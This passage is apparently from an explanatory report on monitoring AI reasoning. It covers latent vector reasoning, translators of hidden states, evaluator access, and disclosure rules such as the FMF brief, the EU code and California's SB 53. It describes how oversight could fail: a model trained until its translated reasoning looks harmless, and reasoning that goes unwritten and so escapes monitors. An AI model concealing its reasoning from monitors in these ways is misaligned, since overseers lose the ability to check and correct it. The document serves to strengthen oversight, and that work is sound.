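A third view is that the form of the reasoning doesn't matter if an overseer can map it back to something readable. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) treats written reasoning as only one way to tell what a system is doing, alongside actions, outputs and other available evidence. Ferreira and colleagues ran experiments with hints and concluded that access to a model's internals mattered more than whether it reasoned in words or vectors. They suggest that designers could reserve some of a model's vectors for information that helps a monitor, and train those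 vectors directly for that purpose.

DiffusionGemma is the best example so far of a model whose vectors turned out to be fairly readable, since they seem to be mostly ordinary guesses about words. A rule that rejected every vector would have discouraged Google DeepMind from building it, and would give designers less reason to look for other readable models.

Checking a company's translator requires the most access, because an evaluator would have to examine hidden states and perhaps the weights. Anthropic has said that it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment, but that such information carries a high risk of leaks. Google DeepMind has said it may provide raw chains of thought to help establish the limits of a model's hidden abilities, if this is proportionate to a specific goal. Neither company promises access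 to hidden states in these statements.

Competition gives a company a strong reason to call its model's vectors readable. Counting DiffusionGemma's vectors as readable reduces its reported depth by a factor of about 26. A company should therefore report the depth both with the vectors counted as readable and with them counted as unreadable, and publish its evidence for the lower figure. Davies and Bearman say that no validated translator exists for reasoning in vectors, and fluent translations of hidden states have often been wrong.

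A developer could also train a model until its translations looked harmless. In *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor and colleagues advise developers to keep their most informative sources of evidence out of training and use them as independent checks, which offers some protection here. For example, an evaluator could keep a probe that the developer had never trained against. If the probe flagged a problem where the translation looked harmless, the developer would have to explain the difference before relying on the translator.

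### What companies and governments have adopted

As of December 2026, most of what companies disclosed was voluntary. That January, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommended in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that industry members develop standard monitorability tests and report the results in model cards as appropriate. It also advised developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", all else being equal.

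Davies and Bearman reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed by mid-October. All three fully reported how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought. They only partly reported how readable and faithful the reasoning is, how much harmful behaviour monitors catch, and what access outsiders have to chains of thought and architecture. Google DeepMind described its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than past models, but still found its reasoning legible.

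Two sets of rules cover some of this information. According to Constantin, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers file the information that Korbak and colleagues recommended reporting with the EU's AI Office. A filing can contain details that a company wouldn't publish, but researchers outside the AI Office may never see them.

Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* explains that California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of models and submit quarterly summaries. This covers some of the unreleased models that concern Redwood, but it only requires developers to report risk, so a company might comply without mentioning that a model loops. No frontier developer appears to have adopted Redwood's full proposal. Neither set of rules is known to limit how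 much a model may compute without writing anything down.
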